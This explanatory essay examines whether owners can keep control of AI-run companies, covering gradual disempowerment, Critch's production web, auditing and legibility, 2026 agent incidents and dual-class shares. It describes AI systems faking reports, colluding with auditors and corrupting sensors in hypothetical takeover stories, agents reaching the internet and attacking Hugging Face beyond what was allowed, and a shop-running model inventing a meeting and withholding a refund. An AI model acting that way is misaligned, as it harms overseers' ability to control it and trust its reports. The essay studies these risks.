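One objection to the gradual route is that if a tiny minority owned most of the wealth, everyone else in a democracy could vote to tax it and share the proceeds. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier in some ways. Governments let people keep much of their income partly to encourage work and enterprise, and this reason disappears when machines do the work. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

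But owners can move their capital. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax, so she puts all her new investment in the other. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after around a decade. If capital earns 100 per cent a year, this will happen within a year. The low-tax country might also grow too powerful for other countries to punish. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a worldwide, steeply progressive tax on capital could stop inequality from becoming extreme.

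In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) chose to examine this conclusion and the claim that workers' share of income will fall to zero. He found the essay's argument hard to follow because it combines so many questions, such as how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. These questions do need separate answers. For example, machines could replace nearly all workers without making international agreement on taxes impossible.

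A more serious reply to the objection is that voters may have lost their leverage by the time they want to use it. Governments today need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the armed forces. A government that got its revenue from a few AI companies and its security from robots would need its citizens much less. Hadshar compares this to the "resource curse", in which rulers who get their money from oil can ignore their citizens.

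In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) argues that owners and workers have always depended on each other, and that AI could end this. Elites would then have no incentive to support a basic income and might want to undo reforms such as public education. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that is bad enough to take seriously.

Trammell and Patel answer that people whose work nobody needs can still have power because they can cause damage. They give the example of a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him, and hope that societies can find a safer way to give everyone a real say. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* objected in a comment on their essay that biological weapons mostly threaten people, so they would do little harm to a state that ran on machines and would give it a reason to want fewer people.

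Hadshar argues that people might not stop an extreme concentration of power in time, even though almost everyone would lose from it, including many who are powerful now. AI could move faster than legislatures and courts, and people might not notice the change or might be busy with a war or mass unemployment. Rising returns on capital could also make many current elites rich enough not to resist.

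She doesn't expect a country like the United States to abolish voting. In the future she described to Qureshi, parties use biased AI systems from big technology companies to choose their candidates. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete by promising larger payments from the state. Voters are getting richer and don't complain. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and what the economy invests in.

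The voters in this scenario receive redistributed income, at least for as long as the payments continue, but they still have no control. A tax that pays everyone an income doesn't give anyone a vote in the companies that produce it. Trammell and Patel similarly say that governments would have to redistribute capital itself, not only the income from it, to keep power widely shared.

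## The view that even owners lose control

On the most pessimistic view, nobody stays in charge of AI-run companies, not even their owners and directors. Each company hands more decisions to AI systems to keep up with its competitors, until the owners' orders no longer have any effect. This can happen without anyone plotting to take control.

Critics mostly accept that companies will hand over a great many decisions. They ask why the owners couldn't take those decisions back.

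### The Production Web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published in March 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how even owners might lose control. A "multipolar" world has many powerful actors instead of one.

His main story starts with office software. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language and planning skills, and technology companies use it to build "management assistants". These programs analyze a company's cash flows, workflows and messages, then recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them and even settle some disputes. It soon replaces managers, including some chief executives, in nearly every industry. Companies that make little use of it fall behind.

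The most automated companies make deals faster and more creatively than other companies, and they begin to trade with each other. Some supply materials, land, construction and utilities, while others use robots to build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One member develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

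At first this benefits customers, who can buy a huge range of goods very cheaply. But human-run banks are too slow for the companies, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. The directors, "concerned and overwhelmed", can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them content. Nobody can win a court case against the companies either, because consumers are better off, which is the test under competition law.

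Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' goals conflict with human survival. By then the factories are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people die out.

Shareholders don't appear in this story. Critch doesn't say when the dividends stop, or whether anyone tries to elect new directors.

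He then changes the details to show how little they matter. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate and keep up with the companies, while governments require the companies to report regularly on how they spend their money and how this benefits society. Some countries attract the companies with looser rules and their economies boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. When people ask their governments to shut the web down, the governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

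A much faster version begins with DAOs, software-run organizations that broker deals over the internet. One of them makes a fortune on the stock market and buys controlling shares in many large real estate companies. It builds free houses for the public, and many existing homeowners receive free cars and yachts so that they won't press for regulation. The DAO gains control of the companies by buying shares in the ordinary way, presumably at a good price for the previous owners.

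Critch calls the pattern behind all these versions a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that tends to reach the same end no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there even though different people take the lead and some wander off and catch up. In the production web, competition keeps the process going, because whenever one company keeps its human managers, another overtakes it. Critch concludes that fixing or shutting down one company's AI systems wouldn't be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

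### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, challenged the story in the comments. He agreed that companies would automate and compete hard, but he couldn't see why their owners would lose out. He asked how a company would lose the goal of benefiting its shareholders if every machine in it had that goal. Such a company, he argued, would also be fully automated, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. He asked when it would start to use its resources against its shareholders, or lose the ability to pay them.

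He added that people already compete and trade. Those who produce more gain more influence, but most of what they make still ends up as something somebody wants. He didn't see why this would change if AI systems faithfully represented the same people.

Christiano also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain the situation openly to the board. Even if it couldn't solve the problem alone, it would want the directors' help, since the coming disaster would ruin its own plans too. If food or oxygen ran short, an AI system that worked for people would try as hard to secure them as the companies in the story try to build factories.

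He could think of two explanations. The chief executives might have delegated their work to AI systems that no longer served the owners, but then the story is about ordinary misalignment. Or the executives might still want to help people but have to spend almost everything on staying competitive. He asked why, in that case, they couldn't build up the company's resources and still let shareholders decide what to do with them.

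Another commenter questioned whether even today's companies aim to benefit their shareholders. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where a shareholder lives, by overcharging her as a customer who can't switch, or by ruining a rival whose shares she also owns. She may lose more from any of these than she gains on her shares in the company. This is a good reason not to tell an AI system simply to maximize the share price. But it doesn't refute Christiano's argument, because an AI system that understood the shareholders' wider interests could take the pollution into account if they asked it to.

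### Why boards might stop checking

Critch replied that the board would already have given up the meetings where such a conversation could happen. In his scenario, the automated chief executive at first meets the directors regularly, and they correct it when it drifts from what they want. But these meetings slow the company down, so the directors increasingly tell it to act without consulting them. It might warn them that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, and they answer, "Do it anyway; done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement. Critch suggested that competition law might be part of the reason.

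In an invented example, two rival companies each make $100 million a year while both hold check-ins. If only one company drops them, it makes $150 million and the other makes $20 million. If both drop them, each makes $90 million. Each company earns more by dropping the check-ins, whatever the other does, so both boards would give in and end up with less money and less oversight than before.

The shareholders in this example still collect $90 million, and no AI system has disobeyed anyone. Either board could bring back its check-ins the next year, but doing so alone would cut its company's profit to $20 million.

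Critch also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. Suppose an AI system makes a million decisions, and each one preserves 99.99 per cent of what the previous decision left of the owners' wishes. If nobody corrects the errors, almost nothing of what the owners originally wanted survives. The same arithmetic applies to Scott Alexander's long chain of companies. Critch thought each board would accept its own small losses while wishing that other boards would stop accepting theirs.

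Christiano answered that such a system is clearly misaligned. If it keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting further and further from what they really want, it is doing what alignment researchers try to prevent. He said the same of a system that takes someone's property and won't return it on request unless she checks on it every day. He accepted that an aligned system might be bad at bargaining. But Critch expected companies to solve alignment because they have strong reasons to, and Christiano couldn't reconcile this with a scenario in which the systems treat their shareholders so badly.

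According to another commenter, the two men might have meant different kinds of check-in. If a small team can complete a check-in in a couple of days, a system that skips it may be only slightly misaligned, and competition causes most of the harm. If a check-in takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the owners never had a system they could trust. Which case is more realistic depends on how well people can understand AI-run companies.

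Other readers wondered why the automated chief executives wouldn't negotiate a slowdown. An AI chief executive could warn its board of the danger, propose an agreement and take it to rival companies, whose AI systems would be reasoning similarly. Critch feared that AI systems would find it easy to make deals about production but hard to make them about protecting human values, which are more complicated. The parts of each company focused only on production would then work together and gradually take over.

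Christiano asked for an example and suggested one about widget makers. Critch's account seemed to require American and Chinese widget makers to cooperate better than the two countries do. But an American company that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that charged for them, and charging is also better for its American owners. Critch said two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both would gain. That is plausible, but their shareholders would gain as well.

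### Does the story need misaligned AI?

In Critch's account, the companies' true goals are "large and opaque networks of parameters" that developers tuned to produce good business results. He preferred to call the companies "imperfectly aligned" but was willing to say "misaligned". He also agreed with a reader that the story depended on both misaligned AI and a failure to coordinate, and that it would no longer be very plausible if people largely solved either problem.

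Critch makes a good case that sensible directors could stop supervising AI systems that obey them, but he doesn't show how the companies become impossible to stop. An obedient AI chief executive that has worked alone for ten years will still close a factory when the board tells it to, even if that is expensive. His ending requires either AI systems that refuse such an order or directors who understand too little to give it in time.

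Christiano is right about this gap, but his objection assumes that companies use AI systems that serve their shareholders, and competition could prevent that. A company that waits two years for a trustworthy system may lose to one that installs an untrustworthy system today. Another commenter, who agreed with Christiano, thought competition was the main reason anyone would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

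That commenter expected governments to step in. In 2021 the United States produced more than $20 trillion of a world economy of over $130 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion. Both governments already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest about the danger, a few governments could force everyone to slow down.

Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would race each other this century, give up control of their technology step by step, and cause human extinction. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3 per cent at most. These are personal guesses, and he said both estimates had fallen significantly over the previous three years or so.

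### Gradual disempowerment

The production web is a story about companies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument that also covers governments and culture. They start by asking why the economy serves people at all.

Part of their answer is explicit influence, where people deliberately try to change what the economy does by boycotting companies, going on strike, giving to charity or avoiding jobs in certain industries. People also have implicit influence, because the economy needs them as workers and customers. When someone buys a coffee, her money gives farmers, shippers and baristas a reason to supply it, even though she isn't trying to change the economy. She has that money mainly because somebody needs her work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national output, and labour's share has stayed around 60 per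 cent for over a century.

Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit influence matters more than explicit influence, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. If AI systems do the work, most people lose their wages, and companies lose much of the spending that guides what they make. Explicit influence also weakens, because a strike achieves little when machines can do the strikers' jobs.

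This argument works better for workers than for shareholders. A shareholder's vote doesn't depend on her having a job, and she can still spend her dividends. The paper's examples of explicit influence don't include shareholder votes, and it accepts that people might live off capital after wages disappear. To show that shareholders lose control too, the paper has to explain why their votes would stop working, and it gives two reasons. Companies that keep strict human oversight will probably lose to companies that don't, and AI systems may work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to oversee them.

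The authors describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people stay rich, but almost all economic activity might eventually serve AI systems, for example by building vast computing centres for calculations that no human understands or wants. A shareholder could live better than she does today and have no say in any of this.

Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet even their basic needs. AI systems might outbid them for land and energy. Companies might also stop maintaining the supply chains that bring people food, because so few of their customers would be human. Suppose a shareholder's dividends double while the prices of food and housing rise tenfold. She can no longer afford basic necessities, even though her company has paid her everything it owes her and entertainment might be almost free.

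According to Kulveit and colleagues, owners could lose control even if every AI system successfully pursued the local goals it had been given. They don't expect governments or culture to correct the problem reliably, because companies can use their wealth to influence both, as the tobacco industry did for decades. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Their suggestions include measuring it, for instance by tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

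### Would a few dozen leaders let it happen?

Tom Davidson, who has also written about AI-enabled coups, responded in a set of rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agreed that most people could lose power this way but doubted that everybody would.

Davidson expects a few countries and AI companies to dominate, with perhaps dozens of people controlling them. If those people had solved alignment, they could ask truthful, superintelligent assistants where their rivalry was leading. Davidson doesn't see why they would keep competing until they had all lost power. They would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. In the check-in example, a board that broke an agreement this year could expect its rival to do the same next year. AI systems could also help the leaders negotiate, and Davidson expects human owners to keep earning income from their capital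 in the meantime.

He guessed that an extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI were each about ten times more likely than everyone losing power despite aligned AI. If he is right, a shareholder with well-aligned AI has more reason to fear a small group of people gaining extreme power than everyone losing it.

Davidson then tried to argue the other side. There might be about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of senior people, and they would all find it much harder to agree. Many of them might prefer flattering AI systems to truthful ones. Companies might stop selling systems that answer truthfully on some topics, because the answers made the companies look bad.

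Countries might also be unable to check that each other's AI systems would keep a promise. One country's AI inspector would need to see the other country's training data and code. The other country would refuse, because the inspector would also be unverified and might pass on secrets. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, but he still thought such large changes were unlikely.

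Kulveit replied in a comment that much depends on what people mean by "aligned". He thinks people could still lose control if the word means that an AI system does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. But he agreed that his scenario requires misalignment if the word means that the system does what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection.

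He also rejected the idea that a few dozen people control large states and companies today. In his view, the person nominally in charge is often more like the institution's servant. His example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from organizations that collected customs in about the 13th century. The king once had a lot of say over these taxes and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he now has very little say over them.

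Kulveit expects AI systems to serve institutions rather than the people who head them. If the American government's systems served the state in general, officials would just approve whatever the systems proposed. If they served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, and Kulveit thinks both the state and its citizens would fight that.

Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't see the problem coming and change the systems' goals. Another commenter pointed out that English kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. The commenter thought this history looked more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual loss of control. Still, the royal family kept its title and its castle, so the king is a good example of how comfortably someone can live after losing control.

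A company could instruct its AI systems to obey whichever board the shareholders elect, as company law expects managers to do, instead of having them serve the institution or its leader. This would protect the owners against the chief executive and the company's own drive to grow. But somebody has to set up the systems and keep them that way, and a chief executive might prefer systems that obey him.

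### Owners watching for their own disempowerment

If self-interest would lead each owner to vote against giving up power, as the optimistic view holds, owners might not need to coordinate. A commenter who made this argument against the paper admitted that everyone's separate attempts to keep power could in principle leave them all with almost none, but he saw no plausible case of this.

One of the paper's authors answered that leaders already serve the institutions they head, in return for status and money, and mostly without realizing it. He also doubted that AI advisers would be free to help. He imagined a man whose AI adviser confirms that he is losing control and that only a massive reform of the government would save him. The adviser then says it can't tell him how to destabilize the government, because that would be illegal, and offers mental health advice instead. A director who relies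 on an adviser supplied by her own company might have the same problem.

A different critic proposed a contest in which two teams of people and AI systems compete for a week and only the more powerful team survives. Team A tells its AI system to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its people stay in charge. The critic predicted that Team A would survive, but its people would no longer be in power. The commenter who trusted owners to protect themselves had earlier told this critic that leaving decisions to AI systems is fine, and that what matters is who ultimately gets to spend the profits.

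The contest assumes most of what it is supposed to prove, namely that keeping people in charge is expensive enough to decide the result and that Team A's people can't take back power after they win. Real companies often survive with somewhat higher costs than their rivals, so a small cost might not matter. The point about profits also has a weakness, because a shareholder who spends her dividends however she likes has some influence over what the economy makes but may still be unable to stop her own company from draining the local river.

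## Whether boards, auditors and owners can understand an AI-run company

A shareholder who wants to stop her company from draining a river must first know that it is doing so. She can't inspect the pumps herself, so she relies on accounts, auditors and directors, all of which give her summaries of information that came from someone else. Her vote is therefore worth little without legibility, the degree to which outsiders can understand what a company is doing and why. Legibility also affects how tempted a board is to stop checking its AI systems, since a check that takes two years is more tempting to skip than one that takes two days.

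### How owners learn about a company now

Managers draw up the accounts, which reduce a year of business to a few pages of revenue, costs, assets and debts. An outside audit firm then tests the accounts by tracing a sample of transactions back to evidence, such as bank records or goods in a warehouse. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must publish audited accounts every year and shorter, unaudited ones every quarter, and they must report some major events within days. Private companies publish far less. Directors see more than shareholders because managers send them papers before each meeting and have to answer their questions, but managers mostly decide what goes into those papers.

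Delaware's courts expect directors to do something about this dependence. In *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company that had made illegal payments to doctors, the court said directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention. Under *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors are liable only if they set up no system at all or knowingly ignored the one they had, and shareholders rarely win these cases.

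Shareholders got further than usual in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board had no food-safety committee and no regular process for discussing safety. Delaware's Supreme Court let the shareholders' case go ahead.

The law requires directors to make an honest effort to stay informed. The directors of an AI-run company could meet this duty, for example by having software send them a safety report every minute, and still learn little. They also wouldn't be knowingly ignoring a warning if they didn't recognize it as one.

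### Too many decisions, too fast and too strange

Random sampling makes a huge number of transactions less of a problem for auditors. Suppose a company makes 50 million payments a year and an auditor checks 3,000 of them at random. If all 3,000 are genuine, she can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one payment in a thousand is false. A random sample of the same size would give her the same confidence about 500 million payments.

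Random samples are much worse at finding a single disastrous act. If one of the 50 million payments buys something terrible, the auditor has a 0.006 per cent chance of picking it. Auditors therefore also check large or unusual items, but to recognise an unusual item they have to know what a normal one looks like.

The speed at which an AI-run company makes decisions is mainly a problem for the board. Directors who meet every two months hear about a decision a month late on average. By then the company might have signed thousands of contracts that depend on the decision, and reversing it may be too expensive.

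Strange decisions are even harder to deal with. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano pointed out that AI systems can think very quickly and study far more data about their field than any person has seen. People who put an AI system to work today often have to understand the field well themselves, but AI could take over that job too. An auditor might then confirm that a company paid for a component and that it arrived, without ever finding out what it does. Shareholders could receive perfectly accurate accounts of their profit and still have no idea what the company was doing to make it.

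### A world in which every report looks good

Christiano had doubted Critch's story about the production web, but in his own *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), people also lose track of their companies. "Outer alignment" refers to whether the goal people train an AI system to pursue is the one they really want. In the story, AI systems run factories, design the machines in them and choose which companies to invest in. At first people can follow all this. Later they can't tell what the robots are doing or why one design is better than another, so they judge by results. They know that Amazon pays its shareholders and that their investments are going up.

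Some early failures are easy to spot, such as an AI financial adviser putting its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. In another, an AI-run factory colludes with the auditors who value its output to get an excellent fourth-quarter report that doesn't correspond to any revenue.

When people discover a fraud, they penalize the AI systems responsible, so the systems learn to avoid anything that would look suspicious later. They also audit the auditors and install extra cameras in case somebody tampers with the first ones. These sensible measures work for a while. Meanwhile, the factories mostly make parts for other factories, and human chief executives sound well informed only because AI assistants write their talking points.

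Eventually nobody can tell a real warning from a false one. Some AI auditors always report that everything is fine. Others, trained to be more suspicious, always find a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people understand. Investigators who take a factory apart can't work out whether it makes widgets or weapons. In the end, every report still looks perfect while AI systems corrupt the sensors and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

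Penalties deter fraud only if somebody is likely enough to notice it. Suppose an AI manager gains 10 points from a faked report and loses 100 if anyone exposes it. Faking loses points on average as long as the chance of exposure is above 10 per cent. If the business becomes so complicated that the chance drops to 5 per cent, faking gains points on average. The owners can raise the penalty to 1,000 points, which deters faking until the chance drops below 1 per cent, but no penalty works if people will never recognize the fraud.

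Christiano didn't present this as his forecast. He assumed that alignment is somewhat harder than he expects and that society handles AI more competently, and still gave the story a worse ending than he thinks likely. He imagined the change taking about three years and thought a slower one would be much less frightening, because people would have time to solve the problems. The story is also consistent with his objection to Critch, since its AI systems served whatever their owners could measure and never really served the owners themselves.

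A second AI auditor helps only if it catches false reports that the first one misses. If each auditor misses one false report in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, only one in a hundred will get past both. But two copies of the same model may miss the same reports. Owners could use auditors built by different developers. They could also plant fake invoices to see which auditors find them, though this tests only for kinds of fraud that somebody has already thought of.

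### How Anthropic watches its agents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already relies on AI to supervise AI. In September 2026 it published figures about its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. About 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000.

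Another system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases go to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand, so people would see roughly one transcript in every one or two million. Anthropic would need more than 400 full-time reviewers for people to spend ten minutes on each flagged transcript. Human review is already slowing other work, since The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that checking code has become the company's new bottleneck.

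The low rate of blocked decisions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses bad decisions. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Still, the agents get closer supervision than human employees do, because no manager could check every decision her staff made before it took effect.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and never meant them to attack a real company. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and two press accounts, Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* and Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*.

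| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal OpenAI team notices |
| Early July | Agent activity causes an outage on an internal platform, but the leaders dealing with it don't know what the agents have been doing |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
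| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report |

OpenAI took about a week to trace the attack to its own agents, and by then the victim had already announced it. The first sign had come more than six weeks before the attack. OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

This was partly an ordinary failure of communication, like the one at Blue Bell. Some employees had seen important evidence, but the leaders who needed it either didn't receive it or didn't grasp what it meant. The agents' activity was also hard to follow because there was so much of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At a minute per item, one person would need 29 working weeks to read everything.

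Anthropic also disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public therefore learned of the earliest break-in at least three months after it happened.

Outsiders then had to rely on the company's explanation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) includes Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming the incidents on the configuration rather than on misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. A shareholder reading the letter before then would have had no good way to judge it.

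These agents were being tested, and OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for its own agents, so the incidents are weak evidence about how an AI system would run a business. They are better evidence about how quickly a company's leaders notice when its systems do something the leaders never asked for. Both companies are among those that know most about AI.

### Tests in which AI runs a shop

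In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic put a Claude model in charge of a small shop. The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) note in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that the model made every key decision, some of them comically bad, and failed to make a profit.

Its records were unreliable too. According to Anthropic's 2025 report, the model told customers to pay into an account it had made up. At one point it claimed to be a person who could deliver goods while wearing a blazer and tie. Its notes then described a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that explained the confusion, but the meeting never happened. An owner who relied on those notes would have believed somebody had already investigated the problem.

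In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine for long periods. Some made money in most of their runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or lost track of an order. One model treated its business as closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

Later models were much better at making money. In February 2026, Andon Labs, which developed the test, ran Claude Opus 4.6 on a newer version, and the model earned more than earlier models had. It also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. An owner who looked only at the bank balance would have seen an excellent year and missed the unpaid refund.

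Owners in a simulation have a big advantage because the simulator keeps the true bank balance and the model can't alter it. Owners of a real AI-run company would need something similar, such as a bank that reports directly to them. An accurate balance would protect the owners' money better than it protected the customer, whose missing refund would only have made the balance look healthier.

### AI systems in the boardroom

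Several companies have given AI systems the title of director or chief executive. *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods* (Romanova, 2025) traces the practice to 2014, when Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. The Chinese company NetDragon names an AI system called Tang Yu as its chief executive, and the Polish company Dictador gave the same title to a robot called Mika.

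Giving an AI system a board title doesn't give it legal powers. Aiden Insight, an AI system on the board of International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi, is a non-voting observer. Delaware requires every director to be a natural person, so an AI system can't legally be a director there. Romanova found no country with legislation on how autonomous AI systems should operate in corporate governance, and she says the existing systems work in practically a legal vacuum.

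An AI system could have a lot of influence over a board without having a vote. If it writes the board papers and answers the directors' questions about them, it largely determines what the directors know. They could vote against its recommendations every time and still never hear about the option they would have preferred. Delaware's rule protects the directors' formal authority but does little to limit this influence.

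### A company that headquarters can understand

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make companies easier to run from the centre. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could gather all the knowledge scattered among people on the spot. A shopkeeper, for example, may know which customer always wants peppermint ice cream. AI can turn more of this knowledge into data that headquarters can use, and help headquarters process far more data than people could.

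Brynjolfsson and Hitzig compare a company whose headquarters owns all the local assets with one whose local managers own them. Their model has N managers, and headquarters can keep track of K of their businesses. Running businesses jointly multiplies the value of extra effort by λ. A manager who works alone gets only a fraction, α, of the value that her extra effort would have if she worked with headquarters. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is sure to produce more when

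λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of only ten cafés, central ownership is guaranteed to be better only if joint management makes extra effort about twelve times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, joint management only has to make extra effort a little over 20 per cent more valuable.

Headquarters used computers to make local decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each one would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list reasons some decisions might stay local. AI can struggle with rare situations, and signals take time to travel, which is why a rover on Mars has to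 act on its own.

This argument is weaker for shareholders because they don't work at headquarters. Debbi Fields helped found her company and worked at its centre, so better information about the shops gave her more control. A person who owns a few shares may learn nothing when headquarters gets more information. If an AI system at headquarters processes all the data, even the directors may see only its summary. The model treats headquarters as a single party and doesn't cover whether it tells the owners the truth.

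### Auditors who work for the owners

Shareholders could use AI themselves. Fagan thinks owners might delegate even the broad supervision of a company to machines. A pension fund could send its own AI auditor to read every contract and message, then ask the auditor in plain language whether the company was draining any rivers. An AI-run company might in one respect be easier to audit than any company today, because it could keep a record of every instruction its systems gave each other. Human managers settle many things in unrecorded conversations.

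The auditor would need access, and companies have reasons to refuse it. Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October 2026, and let it interview staff. METR called its access to the data unprecedented. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. At the time, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time.

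The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. Shareholders may well agree with him, since publishing a company's secrets could lower the value of their shares. An auditor could instead see everything and publish only its conclusions, but shareholders would then have to trust the auditor.

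Anthropic also plans to place evaluators from several outside organizations inside the company. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they will have access comparable to that of employees. They could notice problems that a visitor would miss. But employee-level access wouldn't have been enough at OpenAI in May, when a team saw the agents misbehaving and the company still failed to prevent the attack.

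Governments have begun to encourage or require outside checks. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it gives shareholders no remedy if a company drops its auditor after a bad report. In Illinois, SB 315 puts audit duties into legislation.

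A safety audit and an audit for shareholders would look for different things. A safety auditor might check whether an AI system could help someone build a weapon, and could pass a company that ignores every shareholder vote. Shareholders would want to know whether the systems obey the board, whether the profits are real and what the company would do if they told it to stop. They would also need to get the answers directly from the auditor, because with a summary from management they would still be relying on management's word.

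## Founder votes, trusts and oversight committees

Shareholders who know what their company is doing may still be unable to stop it. At Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic, a founder, a small group or a nonprofit foundation can overrule all the other owners combined. These companies build many of the AI systems that might one day run other businesses, so their voting rules could affect people who own none of their shares.

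### Ten votes a share

Founders often keep control by holding shares with ten votes each and selling one-vote shares to the public. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 13 ten-vote shares and the public owns the other 87. She has 130 of the 217 votes, or 60 per cent, so the public can't outvote her, although she receives only 13 per cent of the dividends.

A founder could keep her majority with an even smaller stake. If she holds a fraction s of the shares, and each of hers carries ten votes to everyone else's one, she has a majority whenever 10s is greater than 1 − s, so any stake above one eleventh, or about 9.1 per cent, is enough. With twenty votes a share, she would need just over one twenty-first, or about 4.8 per cent. Some companies also issue shares with no votes. If 50 of the 100 shares had none, a founder with five ten-vote shares would have 50 votes against the other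 shareholders' 45.

Ten-vote shares normally turn into one-vote shares when the founder sells them. A founder who keeps selling will eventually lose her guaranteed majority, but only after she has sold most of her claim to the profits.

### How founder control ages

A founder may see the point of a project that outsiders consider a waste of money for ten years. Extra votes let her finish it, and investors who dislike the arrangement can buy something else. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel replied in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that this defence of extra votes weakens with time. The founder's skills may go out of date, or she may leave her votes to children with no talent for business. One of their examples was Sumner Redstone, who controlled the media companies Viacom and CBS in his nineties while people close to him fought in court over whether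 he was mentally competent.

Founders are unlikely to give up their extra votes when these become harmful. Suppose a founder owns 10 per cent of a company, and ending her control would raise the total value of its shares by $1 billion. Her stake would gain $100 million. If being in charge is worth $300 million to her, she will refuse, even though she and the other shareholders would be $700 million better off in total.

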